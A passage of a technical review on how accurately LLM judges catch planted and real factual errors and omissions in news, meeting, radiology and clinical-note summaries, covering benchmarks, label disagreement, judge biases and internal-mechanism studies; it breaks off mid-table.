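Ramnath and colleagues conclude that naming their error types improves detection. The three judges that improved gained one to three points, but with only 57 summaries free of hallucinations, chance alone could move any of these scores by about seven points. Some gain was also to be expected, because the annotators had used the same list of error types, so the prompt gave the judge their criteria.

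With the DIAL-SUMMER list of error types, Llama's balanced accuracy on single sentences rose from 60.4% to 63.3%, but its score on whole summaries fell. One likely reason is that it flagged more sentences, and a single false alarm is enough to fail a summary. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of accurate sentences, it will wrongly fail 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of accurate four-sentence summaries. Asgari and colleagues' longer checklists had the same effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

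In a second experiment, the judges looked for one type of error at a time. The examples below are variations on a conversation in which a person asks for a steak and mushroom recipe.

| Error | Example | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | The last two turns change places | 78.4 | 73.4 |
| Added explanation | The person asked "probably because they were hungry" | 72.9 | 73.2 |
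| Wrong speaker | The assistant, not the person, calls the recipe yummy | 70.8 | 72.9 |
| Wrong link | Roasted beets and potato salad become roasted potato and beet salad | 68.8 | 54.1 |
| Added conversation | The person also asks for a side of greens | 62.8 | 64.7 |
| Changed meaning | Mushroom becomes tofu | 55.0 | 51.6 |

The last row is the closest to a planted swap, and both judges scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. They might still have noticed the tofu, because "changed meaning" also covers exaggeration, questions rewritten as statements and misread idioms. Ramnath and colleagues say that their annotators marked this category fairly harshly and that the models may tolerate more. A judge could also lose marks for reporting a real error under the wrong heading, as GPT-4 did when Laban and colleagues asked it to look for only one type of error. The low scores are good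 evidence that judges and annotators disagree about which shifts of meaning count as errors, but weaker evidence that judges miss wrong names and numbers.

### Summaries that divide the detectors

For *FaithBench* (2024), Bao, Li and colleagues deliberately collected hard cases. They ran five automatic detectors, two of them prompted GPT models, on summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept articles for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, and had people mark the errors. With no worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo reached a balanced accuracy of 57.7%, GPT-4o 56.3% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 44.9%.

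Because the summaries were selected for disagreement between detectors, it is unsafe to conclude from these scores, as some do, that judges are no better than chance. If two detectors give opposite verdicts on a summary, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such summaries is 50% however good they are on the rest. The detectors used for selection included GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo was not used for selection and also did badly, but it probably shares many of GPT-4o's weaknesses.

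Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested the same judges on this collection and three others with real errors. Using Luo and colleagues' step-by-step prompt, they found these balanced accuracies:

| Judge | AggreFact (news) | RAGTruth (summaries) | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
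| o3-mini-high | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.4 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.2 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 58.8 |

Outside FaithBench, every score is between 73% and 86%. On FaithBench, GPT-4o scored about six points higher than in the original study, although the prompt came from the same paper. This is probably partly because the two studies treated doubtful cases differently. Bao and colleagues' annotators could label an unsupported statement "benign" if it was true or harmless, or "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree about it. Bao and colleagues counted benign cases as accurate and questionable ones as errors, whereas Tamber and colleagues left out both.

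Tamber and colleagues then tested FaithJudge, a method that shows the judge the other nine summaries of the same article, with the errors that people had marked in them. On FaithBench, o3-mini-high's score rose from 68.8% with its best ordinary prompt to 84.0% with FaithJudge. It caught 322 of 396 clearly wrong summaries (81%) and passed 176 of 203 accurate ones (87%). As the researchers added more annotated summaries, the judge caught more errors and raised only slightly more false alarms.

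This method is good for comparing summarisers on a fixed set of articles, but its results are weak evidence of how well a judge would check a summary of a new document, for which no marked summaries exist. Different models may make the same mistake about the same passage, and the judge then only has to recognise an error that someone has already pointed out. GPT-4 improved for a similar reason when Laban and colleagues gave it an accurate summary alongside the edited one.

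### The same judges on planted and real errors

To test directly whether results on planted errors also hold for errors that people marked in real summaries, a study would have to use the same judges and prompts on both. *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its judges classified news summaries as fully supported, unsupported but true, or unsupported and false.

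A program planted errors by adding a description to a name in an accurate summary. It might describe Belfast as "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but absent from the article, or as "a city in America". The real errors came from the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. The scores below are F1, averaged so that each class counts equally.

| Judge | Planted | Real |
|---|---|---|
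| GPT-4o | 0.461 | 0.417 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.460 | 0.396 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.328 | 0.247 |
| Random guessing | 0.319 | 0.258 |

All three judges, and random guessing, scored lower on the real errors than on the planted ones. The planted set has roughly equal numbers in each class, while 92% of the real set is unsupported and false, which makes the other two classes rare and hard to score well on. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.044 and the score for guessing fell by 0.061, so the difference in class sizes could explain GPT-4o's entire drop, and the experiment doesn't show that real errors are harder.

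Qi and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes, and their results support an earlier finding about true additions. In 19 of the 30, the judge accepted the added information, either because it relied on information from its training or because it assumed that the article supported the addition.

Comparisons between studies give mixed results on whether planted or real errors are harder to detect. GPT-4's balanced accuracy on edited summaries of meetings in SummEdits was 80.4%. When it judged whole summaries of council meetings in TofuEval, it reached 80.0% for marginal topics but only 56.6% for main ones, so some real errors were much harder to detect than the planted ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on the subtle one-phrase edits in SummExecEdit was 73%, lower than on three of the four collections of real errors above. The prompts differed, which matters because the SummExecEdit prompt required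 a verdict before any reasoning. Still, these results don't suggest a fixed relationship between accuracy on planted errors and accuracy on real ones, and TofuEval's two sets of topics show how much a miss rate can change with the kind of error.

### LLM-AggreFact in late 2026

The best current figures come from LLM-AggreFact, which Kumar and colleagues used to compare judges with and without the source. Its full test set has 29,320 statements from 11 datasets. Some are summaries, but most are parts of answers to questions. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes the standings on 15 November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson's company sells the checking system that the paper is named after.

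| System | Average of 11 datasets | AggreFact-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs) | 79.5 | 67.6 |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 79.0 | 67.3 |
| Decider v1.2 (Perplexity) | 78.7 | 65.5 |
| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe) | 78.7 | 67.2 |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 78.5 | 63.9 |

The five systems below GauntletScore hold the top places on the public leaderboard. They are "decision models", which answer fixed questions with probabilities instead of writing text, so they aren't prompt-based judges in the usual sense. GauntletScore combines two such models with a general frontier model, which Hobbs and Hinson don't name. They also tested that model alone, with one plain instruction, on 2,992 of the statements. It scored 79.6%, about the same as the specialised systems. It missed 20.5% of unsupported statements and rejected 20.3% of supported ones.

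Two decision models with nearly the same balanced accuracy behaved quite differently. On the same sample, they missed about a third of the unsupported statements and rejected about a tenth of the supported ones.

AggreFact-CNN is the most relevant dataset for small errors, because it pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences that are mostly right. The leading systems also do worse on it than on any other dataset except one of expert questions. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 wrong summaries, while one of the decision models inside it caught only 21 when used alone. Among 15 summaries that the whole system got right and the single model got wrong, eight depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time to isolate a wrong detail, which fits GPT-4's improvement on TofuEval. AI agents made this count, and no person checked it. The figures are also rough because there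 were only 57 wrong summaries, and the 95% interval for GauntletScore's balanced accuracy runs from 69.8% to 83.0%.

### When people disagree about the errors

Some of those 57 summaries may not be wrong at all. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, took 1,749 statements from LLM-AggreFact and three other collections and looked for bad labels. Four models judged each statement. When a model disagreed with the human label and three further checks found its reasoning sound, two of the researchers examined the case by hand. There were 344 such cases:

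| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The label was ambiguous | 159 |
| The label was wrong | 117 |
| The model was wrong | 68 |

When a model gave a well-argued verdict against the label, it was clearly mistaken only a fifth of the time. The sample included 47 AggreFact-CNN summaries labelled as unsupported, but only 21 were still clear cases after the review. If the full set had the same problem, a perfect judge would seem to miss more than half of its errors, so catching 33 of 57 would not show that a judge was poor.

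Seo and colleagues warn against applying their rates to the full collections, because they had first filtered out many vague statements and balanced the labels. Their method also somewhat favours the models, because the reviewers read a model's argument before deciding and never reviewed errors that both the models and the original annotators had missed. Even so, faulty labels affect scores substantially. In their sample, 6.7% of labels were wrong and 9.1% were ambiguous, so a perfect judge that matched the label on half of the ambiguous cases would agree with only about 89% of the labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1, averaged over the two labels, rose from 76.0% to 86.0% after the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases. On the cleaned set, o1 had the best result of the 13 models, reaching 88.7% with nine worked examples in the prompt.

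Careful annotation reduces labelling mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. TofuEval's linguists agreed only moderately about which sentences were wrong, with a kappa of 0.42 for interviews and 0.34 for council meetings. Tang and colleagues then reviewed the linguists' explanations and cleared sentences that had been marked for a bad reason, such as leaving something out. This review couldn't find errors the linguists had missed, because those had no explanations to check. Peisakhovsky and colleagues re-examined another collection and found errors in about a quarter of the supposedly consistent summaries, which suggests that missed errors can be common.

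Most of FaithBench's 11 annotators were specialists in detecting hallucinations, but on their first independent pass their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After the annotators discussed their labels, Bao and colleagues measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 when they considered only the clearly accurate and clearly wrong summaries, and 0.58 when they counted questionable cases as a separate class. A judge that reads each summary once, alone, works as the annotators did on their first pass, but its score depends on the labels they agreed on after discussion.

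Models disagree with one another over the same kinds of cases. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the statements that Seo and colleagues considered clear and 69.2% of those they considered ambiguous.

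## Studies of how a judge arrives at its rating

A miss rate measures how often a judge overlooks errors, but not why. A judge that accepts a wrong figure may have relied on what it learned in training instead of the source, or rated the summary as more accurate because it was well written. It may also have detected the error internally but still given a high rating. Researchers have tested parts of these explanations by altering the source, damaging one quality of a text at a time, and examining the computations inside small judge models.

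### When the judge's own knowledge contradicts the source

Peisakhovsky and colleagues suspected that judges accept true but unsupported details because they already know them. Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether such knowledge can outweigh the source. They used ConflictBank, a collection of facts from Wikipedia. Each fact comes with a false variant and with an article altered to support that variant. Suppose that the original article gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm, which is correct, and the altered one gives it as Vienna. This makes four combinations:

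| Source | Summary | Does the source support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (Ulm) | Ulm | Yes | Yes |
| True (Ulm) | Vienna | No | No |
| Altered (Vienna) | Vienna | Yes | No |
| Altered (Vienna) | Ulm | No | Yes |

The true article and the judge's memory both support Ulm. The altered article conflicts with that memory, and a judge of factual consistency should follow the article and prefer Vienna.

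GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases when the source was true and in about 3% when it was altered. The rate rose about fifteenfold but remained small. A judge that knew every fact and ignored the source would have preferred the unsupported summary every time the source was altered. GPT-4o-mini nearly always followed the source, even though the experiment was designed to mislead it.

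The 3% counts only complete reversals, so it understates the influence of memory. If the judge gave the supported summary 90 out of 100 and the unsupported one 85, the case would not count, yet someone who saw only the unsupported summary might accept it. The average gap between the two scores narrowed when the sources were altered, and chance is very unlikely to explain the change (p < 0.001). But the narrower gap could mean either that the judge was too generous to true, unsupported summaries, which would lead it to miss errors, or that it was too harsh on false, supported ones, which would not.

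Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures in *Judging Against the Reference*. Their 13 judges marked answers to questions against a reference answer, which the researchers sometimes replaced with a wrong one. One false reference named Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judges were meant to check whether each answer agreed with the reference, even if the reference was wrong. The table shows the percentage of wrong verdicts on one set of 1,000 questions, where the researchers picked the false references at random from answers of the same type.

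| Judge | Correct reference: accepted a contradicting answer | False reference: accepted a contradicting but true answer | False reference: rejected a matching answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 8.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | 8.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3 | 25.9 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.9 | 35.4 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 1.3 |

GPT-4o did badly mainly because it rejected answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5 almost never did this. Its overall accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, compared with up to 48.7 points for GPT-4o. But GPT-5 accepted true answers that contradicted the reference nearly as often as GPT-4o did. Its much better overall score doesn't show this failure, which is the one relevant to missed errors. When the false references were plausible, the rate of accepting such answers fell to about 3% for both models.

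A further test gives good evidence that the judges' knowledge caused the loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues found questions that a judge answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the reference. The loss almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a wrong reference when it matched their own answer.

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step on science questions reduced its loss of accuracy from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible false references but increased it from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them its reasoning used outside knowledge. Telling the model to use only the reference reduced the loss with random references, but it was still 34.1 points.

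*Task Matters* (2025) suggests that contradictions between a text and a judge's knowledge may bias stronger judges more. It bases this on how GPT-5.2 handled such contradictions in other tasks, so it is a conjecture about judging, and GPT-5's overall results here suggest the opposite.

These experiments support Peisakhovsky and colleagues' explanation for true additions, but they used short reference answers rather than source documents, and Lee and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to summaries. Knowledge from training can't explain why a judge accepts £2.4 million in the council summary, because the judge didn't learn the council's budget in training.

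### When one quality affects the rating of another

A judge's faithfulness rating may also partly reflect grammar or style. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) first noted that GPT-3.5's ratings of SummEval summaries for different qualities, such as fluency and consistency, mostly correlated with one another much more strongly than people's ratings did.

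That alone doesn't prove confusion, since good summaries might be good in several ways. So the researchers made 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 texts (summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables), each meant to damage one quality. GPT-4 wrote 14 kinds, and simple rules produced the other four. The judge then rated every version from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, one criterion at a time, writing a short analysis before each rating. The unedited texts generally scored about 5.

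Forty annotators judged which criteria each kind of edit should affect. When they had detailed definitions, their answers matched the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases, although they saw only four of the original texts.

The table shows how many points the average rating fell. The examples come from a summary in which Josh wants to buy a tablet and will call Brian for advice. GPT-4 rated only a fifth of the texts.

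| Edit | Example | Fluency, GPT-3.5 | Faithfulness, GPT-3.5 | Overall, GPT-3.5 | Overall, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting facts | Apple becomes the best brand, not a worse one | 2.80 | 3.49 | 3.09 | 3.54 |
| Different entities | Tablet becomes smartphone | 1.97 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.94 |
| Invented details | Josh will call "around 6 PM" | 0.27 | 1.01 | 0.39 | 1.22 |
| Negation | Josh will not call Brian | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 1.93 |
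| Spelling mistakes | "Josh wantts to buy" | 3.27 | 0.69 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| Wrong verb forms | "Josh want to buying" | 2.43 | 0.56 | 1.30 | 2.20 |

Conflicting facts lowered GPT-3.5's fluency rating by 2.80 points, although the sentences still read well. They lowered its rating for non-contradiction, the criterion they were meant to damage, by only a little more (3.68 points). The judge detected the conflicting facts, but the drop in fluency is clear evidence that it confused the criteria.

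The faithfulness ratings are more worrying for anyone who wants to find small errors. Spelling mistakes lowered GPT-3.5's faithfulness rating by 0.69 points, while reversing a statement lowered it by 0.42. If both summaries started at 5, an accurate but misspelt one would average 4.31, and a well-spelt one with a reversed statement would average 4.58. The comparison is slightly unfair because, in the published example, the spelling edit introduces five mistakes while the negation changes one sentence. Comparisons between factual edits have the same problem, since the example of conflicting facts changes three statements.

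GPT-4 lowered its overall rating by 1.93 points after the negation, while GPT-3.5 lowered its rating by 0.31. However, GPT-4 was worse than GPT-3.5 at keeping unrelated ratings steady after contradictions and grammar mistakes, so a judge can be better at detecting errors and still confuse criteria more.

Hu and colleagues did not test whether good writing hides factual errors by keeping the faithfulness rating high, though it would be natural to infer this. To test it, an experimenter would have to plant the same error in well-written and badly written versions of a summary and compare how often the judge noticed it.

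Explicitly telling the judges to consider only the stated criterion reduced the confusion slightly and inconsistently, and the ratings followed a similar pattern even when the researchers left the criterion blank. Hu and colleagues infer that the models have a default way of judging quality, which is plausible but rests on the ratings alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows the common advice to have judges rate one criterion at a time, so that their impression of one doesn't affect their ratings of the others. Hu and colleagues' judges already did this, so the precaution isn't enough by itself.

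People make the same mistake, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 models that scored school essays. When models and people scored the same essays, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of the two human raters. A first comparison had suggested that the models were more prone to it than people on average, but it used different material for the two groups. Essay scoring is a different task from judging summaries, but the same-essay comparison is a good reason not to treat mixing up criteria as a fault unique to language models.

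### When a claim becomes more certain

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* compared two kinds of edits to scientific claims that leave the subject the same. One widens the scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. The other strengthens the claim, for example from "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". Seven judges assessed whether each claim went beyond its evidence.

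With cut-offs that kept verdicts the same after at least 90% of harmless edits, the seven judges changed their verdicts after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the meaning. All seven were less sensitive to edits that made a claim stronger than to edits that widened its scope, by an average of 12 percentage points. A looser cut-off would catch more of both kinds of edit but also cause more false alarms.

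This result shows a pattern in what judges miss but doesn't explain why they miss it. A summariser can make this kind of error by changing one word, as when a report says that the council "may" spend £4.2 million and the summary says that it will. The judges in this experiment did not assess summaries, but the result is consistent with Thorat and colleagues' finding that the errors all their judges accepted included slight shifts of meaning.

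### Tracing a rating through the model

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) examined the internal workings of two small models trained to evaluate text, Themis (8 billion parameters) and Prometheus 2 (7 billion), which Gharsallah and colleagues had also tested. Because of that training, neither is strictly a prompt-based judge.

Each model processes text in 32 layers. At every layer, it represents each word or piece of a word as a set of numbers called activations. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a component called an MLP then transforms the information at each position. The model produces its rating at the final position, after the last layer.

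GPT-4o planted one error in each of a set of CNN/DailyMail summaries. Four kinds of error were factual: a swapped name, a wrong number or date, a wrong pronoun or other reference, and an antonym or negation. The other four damaged prepositions, tenses, spelling or word order. Vasava and Jiang then used activation patching to find which parts of the model carried the effect of the error:

1. Run the judge on the accurate summary and save its activations.
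2. Run it on the corrupted summary and record the lower rating.
3. Run it on the corrupted summary again, but replace the activations at one place with those saved from the accurate summary.
4. Measure how far the rating moves back towards its original value.

The formula is

effect = (X_patched − X_corrupt) / (X_clean − X_corrupt)

where X is a measure of the judge's output. For some of the tests, X was the expected rating, which is each rating from 1 to 5 multiplied by its probability and added up. If the judge gives a 70% probability to a 5, 20% to a 4 and 10% to a 3, the expected rating is 4.6. Suppose that the error lowers it to 3.6 and that patching one place brings it back to 4.1. The effect is (4.1 − 3.6)/(4.6 − 3.6), or 0.5, so restoring that place undoes half of the damage. An effect of 1 would undo all of it.

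The results suggest that the judge works in two stages. In the first, up to layer 15, the first few layers register the altered word, attention compares it with other text, and layers 13 to 15 carry the result to the final position. In Prometheus, some later layers also help carry it. In the second stage, the MLPs above layer 15 turn this information into a rating.

To see at which layer the rating forms, Vasava and Jiang converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the five ratings, as if the model had stopped there. In Themis, all five probabilities stayed near zero until about layer 22 and rose most steeply at layer 26. In Prometheus, they rose most steeply at layer 25. Each model's layer of steepest rise was the same for every type of error and for a second collection, XSum.

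The judges penalized some types of error more than others. Themis gave a 2 for swapped names and for antonyms or negations, a 4 for wrong tenses and a 3 for everything else, so a wrong number got the same rating as a spelling mistake. Prometheus gave a 1 for swapped names and for antonyms or negations, and a 4 for most other errors. Vasava and Jiang did not try to make the errors equally serious, so some of these differences may be reasonable, but a wrong sum of money can matter as much to a reader as a wrong name.

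*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that patching results depend on the prompts, the pairs of texts and the measure of output. In their patching experiment, Vasava and Jiang varied the texts but used only one prompt for each judge.

### Why the traced errors are not the missed ones

Vasava and Jiang's account covers only errors that the judges detected, because they excluded every pair in which the expected rating moved by less than 0.05 points. Their formula for the effect of patching divides by that change, so the result is meaningless when the change is close to zero. For example, if an error lowers the expected rating from 4.60 to 4.59 and patching raises it to 4.62, the effect is 0.03/0.01, or 3.

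Only about 50 to 70% of the pairs with factual errors passed this filter. In the remaining 30 to 50%, the error hardly changed the rating. An explanation of missed errors would need to cover these pairs, but Vasava and Jiang acknowledge that their study leaves them out. The share of errors missed in practice is probably even higher, because a shift of 0.05 would rarely change a whole-number rating, and even a harmless rewording can cause a shift that small.

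The two stages suggest two possible causes. If the early layers fail to detect the conflict between the summary and the article, the judge would need help finding the right passage. If they detect it but the later layers fail to lower the rating, the judge might need only a different way of reporting its verdict. The experiment doesn't show which cause is more common.

### Judgements lost on the way to the output

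Some evidence for the second possibility comes from general models. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The tasks included judging grammar, sentence similarity, and whether one sentence follows from another, but not checking summaries.

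For each task, the researchers traced which of the model's components affected its answer when it gave a rating from 1 to 5 and when it chose a label such as yes or no. Many of the same components in the middle and later layers were active in both cases. Other components, mostly near the end of the model, were used for only one format. The researchers concluded that the model first forms a judgement and then converts it into the requested format, and that the conversion is fragile.

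To test whether the shared components carry the judgement, Feldhus and colleagues copied their activations from a prompt that had earned a top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally get a negative answer. If the components do carry it, the answer should become positive. In Qwen2.5 7B, it did in at least 99% of cases on three of the five tasks. The effect was much weaker in the other four models on the task closest to checking facts, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the answer changed in no more than 4.2% of cases. The researchers attribute these failures to the conversion stage, but they acknowledge that the copied activations may have been specific to the rating format.

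So, in at least some models and tasks, a judgement can exist inside a model without reaching its answer. Similarly, GPT-4 Turbo mentioned errors in its explanations but did not reflect them in its scores, although nobody has traced that model's computations. Feldhus and colleagues also read a rating from the shared components instead of the model's written answer. In four of the five models, this rating matched a small set of human preferences between answers better than the written rating did. Applying the same method to summaries with planted errors would help show whether judges miss small errors or notice them but don't report them.

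## Planted errors in medical text

In medical text, a single wrong or missing word can change a patient's treatment. Guo and colleagues planted errors in summaries of published biomedical research, but newer studies use text about individual patients, such as radiology reports and consultation notes. Several also test omissions, which most tests of factual consistency leave out because an omission doesn't make a summary false.

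### False and missing findings in radiology reports

For *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 plant one to three errors in radiology reports from RaTE-Eval, a collection that covers nine imaging methods and 22 parts of the body. GPT-4.1 inserted false findings or removed real ones, then checked that the result was medically plausible. An expert who read 100 of the edited reports found six implausible.

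The judges compared each edited report with the original and counted the significant errors. All of them found most of the false findings, but they undercounted missing findings whenever a report had more than one. The table shows Kendall's tau between the number of errors planted and the number that GPT-4.1 mini counted.

| Prompt | False findings | Missing findings |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN, which asks for a list of errors | 0.91 | 0.75 |
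| VERT, which also asks for an overall score | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| VERT with ten worked examples | 0.87 | 0.74 |

These figures are correlations, so they don't give the share of errors the judges detected. A judge might also mention two missing findings in one complaint, which would lower its count even though it noticed both. The gap is therefore good evidence that judges miscount omissions, but weaker evidence that they overlook them.

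The gap also didn't appear with real errors in RadEval, a set of chest X-ray reports in which experts had marked the errors. The correlations for false and missing findings all fell between 0.52 and 0.59. Most judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported too many errors when the experts had marked fewer than six and too few when they had marked more. So on a nearly accurate report, these judges are more likely to report errors that aren't there than to miss every real one.

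### Why an omission is harder to notice

A judge can check a false statement by looking up its subject in the source. If a note says that a patient has no allergies, the judge can search the consultation transcript for allergies and find the contradiction. To notice that the note leaves out an allergy, the judge has to start from the transcript, pick out each fact, decide whether the note needs it, and check that the note doesn't express it in other words.

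Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite a further explanation from AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models compared documents with shortened versions. The explanation is that a model's attention has nothing to attach to where text is missing. Marking the gaps with placeholders restored much of the lost accuracy, but doing this for a new summary requires already knowing what is missing.

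The judges in Peisakhovsky and colleagues' study flagged omissions even after being told to ignore them, but finding something that a summary leaves out is much easier than telling a serious omission from ordinary brevity.

### Missing facts in notes of consultations

Fox and colleagues tested this on the kind of notes that AI scribes draft from recorded consultations. They made 500 pairs, each with an accurate note and a copy containing one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

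Accurate notes to start from were hard to find. Language models audited 98 clinician-written notes and reported at least one significant discrepancy with the transcript in every note, so the researchers repaired the notes before using them. Removing a fact was also hard, because notes often state the same fact more than once. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

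The main judge was GPT-5.4, which read the transcript and one note at a time. Fox and colleagues tried eight set-ups and report that the judge ranked the accurate note higher in 79 to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but only 50 to 63% of pairs with omissions (counting ties as half). In four of the set-ups, however, the judge only had to check whether the transcript supported everything in the note, so accepting a note with an omission would be correct. The table gives results for the other four, in which the judge also had to check whether anything important was missing.

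| Answer | Added or altered content: pairs ranked correctly | Omissions: pairs ranked correctly | Notes with an omission flagged | Accurate notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, asked once | 79% | 54% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Yes or no, asked eight times | 87% | 59% | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score from 0 to 10, asked once | 90% | 59% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Score from 0 to 10, asked eight times | 94% | 63% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

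Even when the yes-or-no question covered omissions, the judge flagged notes with a missing fact only slightly more often than complete ones. It would probably have raised most of its objections to the incomplete notes even without the planted omissions.

Like BUMP's consistency score, the high figures for added and altered content are not detection rates. Fox and colleagues also tested the last set-up in the table on MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians. With the cut-off set to allow 10% false alarms, it caught 51.3% of the errors. The judge had no source document in that test and might do better with one, but the result is a reason not to read 94% as the share of errors caught.

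GPT-5.4 also had to answer without reasoning first. When it was allowed to reason at length on a smaller set of pairs, it ranked 67% of omissions correctly with the single-score prompt, up from 57%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose reasoning can't be turned off completely, did better on single notes. With a prompt that asked for a score and covered completeness, it flagged 19 to 21% of the notes with omissions and 1 to 4% of the accurate ones. It still ranked added and altered content far more reliably than omissions, so the difference isn't unique to GPT-5.4.

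### Checking one fact at a time

The best results came from replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of closed ones:

1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all, and a further check looks again for the absent ones.
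4. A program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This pipeline caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the accurate ones. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found no general benefit from splitting a summary into claims, but their judges were looking for false or unsupported statements. Splitting the source can reveal omissions, which splitting the summary can't do because the missing facts aren't in it.

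The list of facts helped only a little by itself. On the smaller set of pairs, giving the judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its accuracy in ranking omissions from 57% to 63%. A pipeline that required a separate verdict on every fact reached 79%.

The method for turning verdicts into a final decision also matters. Accurate notes contained an average of 95.3% of the roughly 38 facts on their lists, compared with 92.9% for notes with an omission. The pipeline caught 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1% when it applied a cut-off to that percentage. When it applied the rule about critical facts to the same verdicts, it caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

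A single prompt did better than the pipeline at about a tenth of the cost. The prompt, which came from an automatic search, had the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. With this prompt and room to reason, GPT-5.4 caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of accurate ones. Unlike the pipeline, this method gave only a score and did not identify the missing fact.

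Both methods did worst when the removed fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The pipeline caught none of these 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. Fox and colleagues count them as failures because the remaining mention was usually under a different heading, where a reader might overlook it. But a judge that accepts such a note is arguably right, since the information is there. Without these cases, the detection rates rise to 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the single prompt, so both still miss more than half of the clearer omissions.

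Checking for missing facts can also make a judge less sensitive to false ones. The pipeline's average score correctly ranked only 66% of the pairs with added or altered content, compared with 98% for the single prompt. The pipeline did worse because an invented statement doesn't reduce the number of real facts in the note. Anyone using it needs a separate check for false statements.

The rates changed sharply on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods, with the same cut-offs, on 261 notes from *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes that had a verified omission and 22.4% of those with no verified fault. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the companion study didn't count, but a cut-off chosen on planted errors can't be relied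 on elsewhere.

The lead author works for Composo, which runs a judge of clinical notes in production, and the physician who checked the benchmark co-wrote the paper. These connections are unlikely to explain the general difference between added and missing content, because it is so large, but the advantage of the two recommended methods should be tested independently.

### Errors planted before the summary is written

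Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, altered the source instead of the summary. They either replaced medical terms in the conclusions of 300 CT and MRI reports, for example "mild" with "severe", or removed findings. Six models then summarised the original and altered versions for patients. A faithful summary of the altered version should repeat the planted changes, so the experiment mainly tests the summarisers.

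GPT-5 was the main judge, and MedGemma, an open model adapted for medicine, was the alternative. The judge first listed the findings with their location, severity and certainty. It then compared the lists and decided whether the summary of the altered report reflected the edits, preserved the other facts, kept the right degree of certainty and included nothing made up. Unlike a judge in ordinary use, it had both the original and the altered report.

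Two radiologists rated 105 of the same cases, all summarized by GPT-5-mini. The table shows agreement as F1, averaged over the possible answers. Cells with two figures list the first radiologist's, then the second's.

| Question | GPT-5 and each radiologist | MedGemma and each radiologist | Between radiologists |
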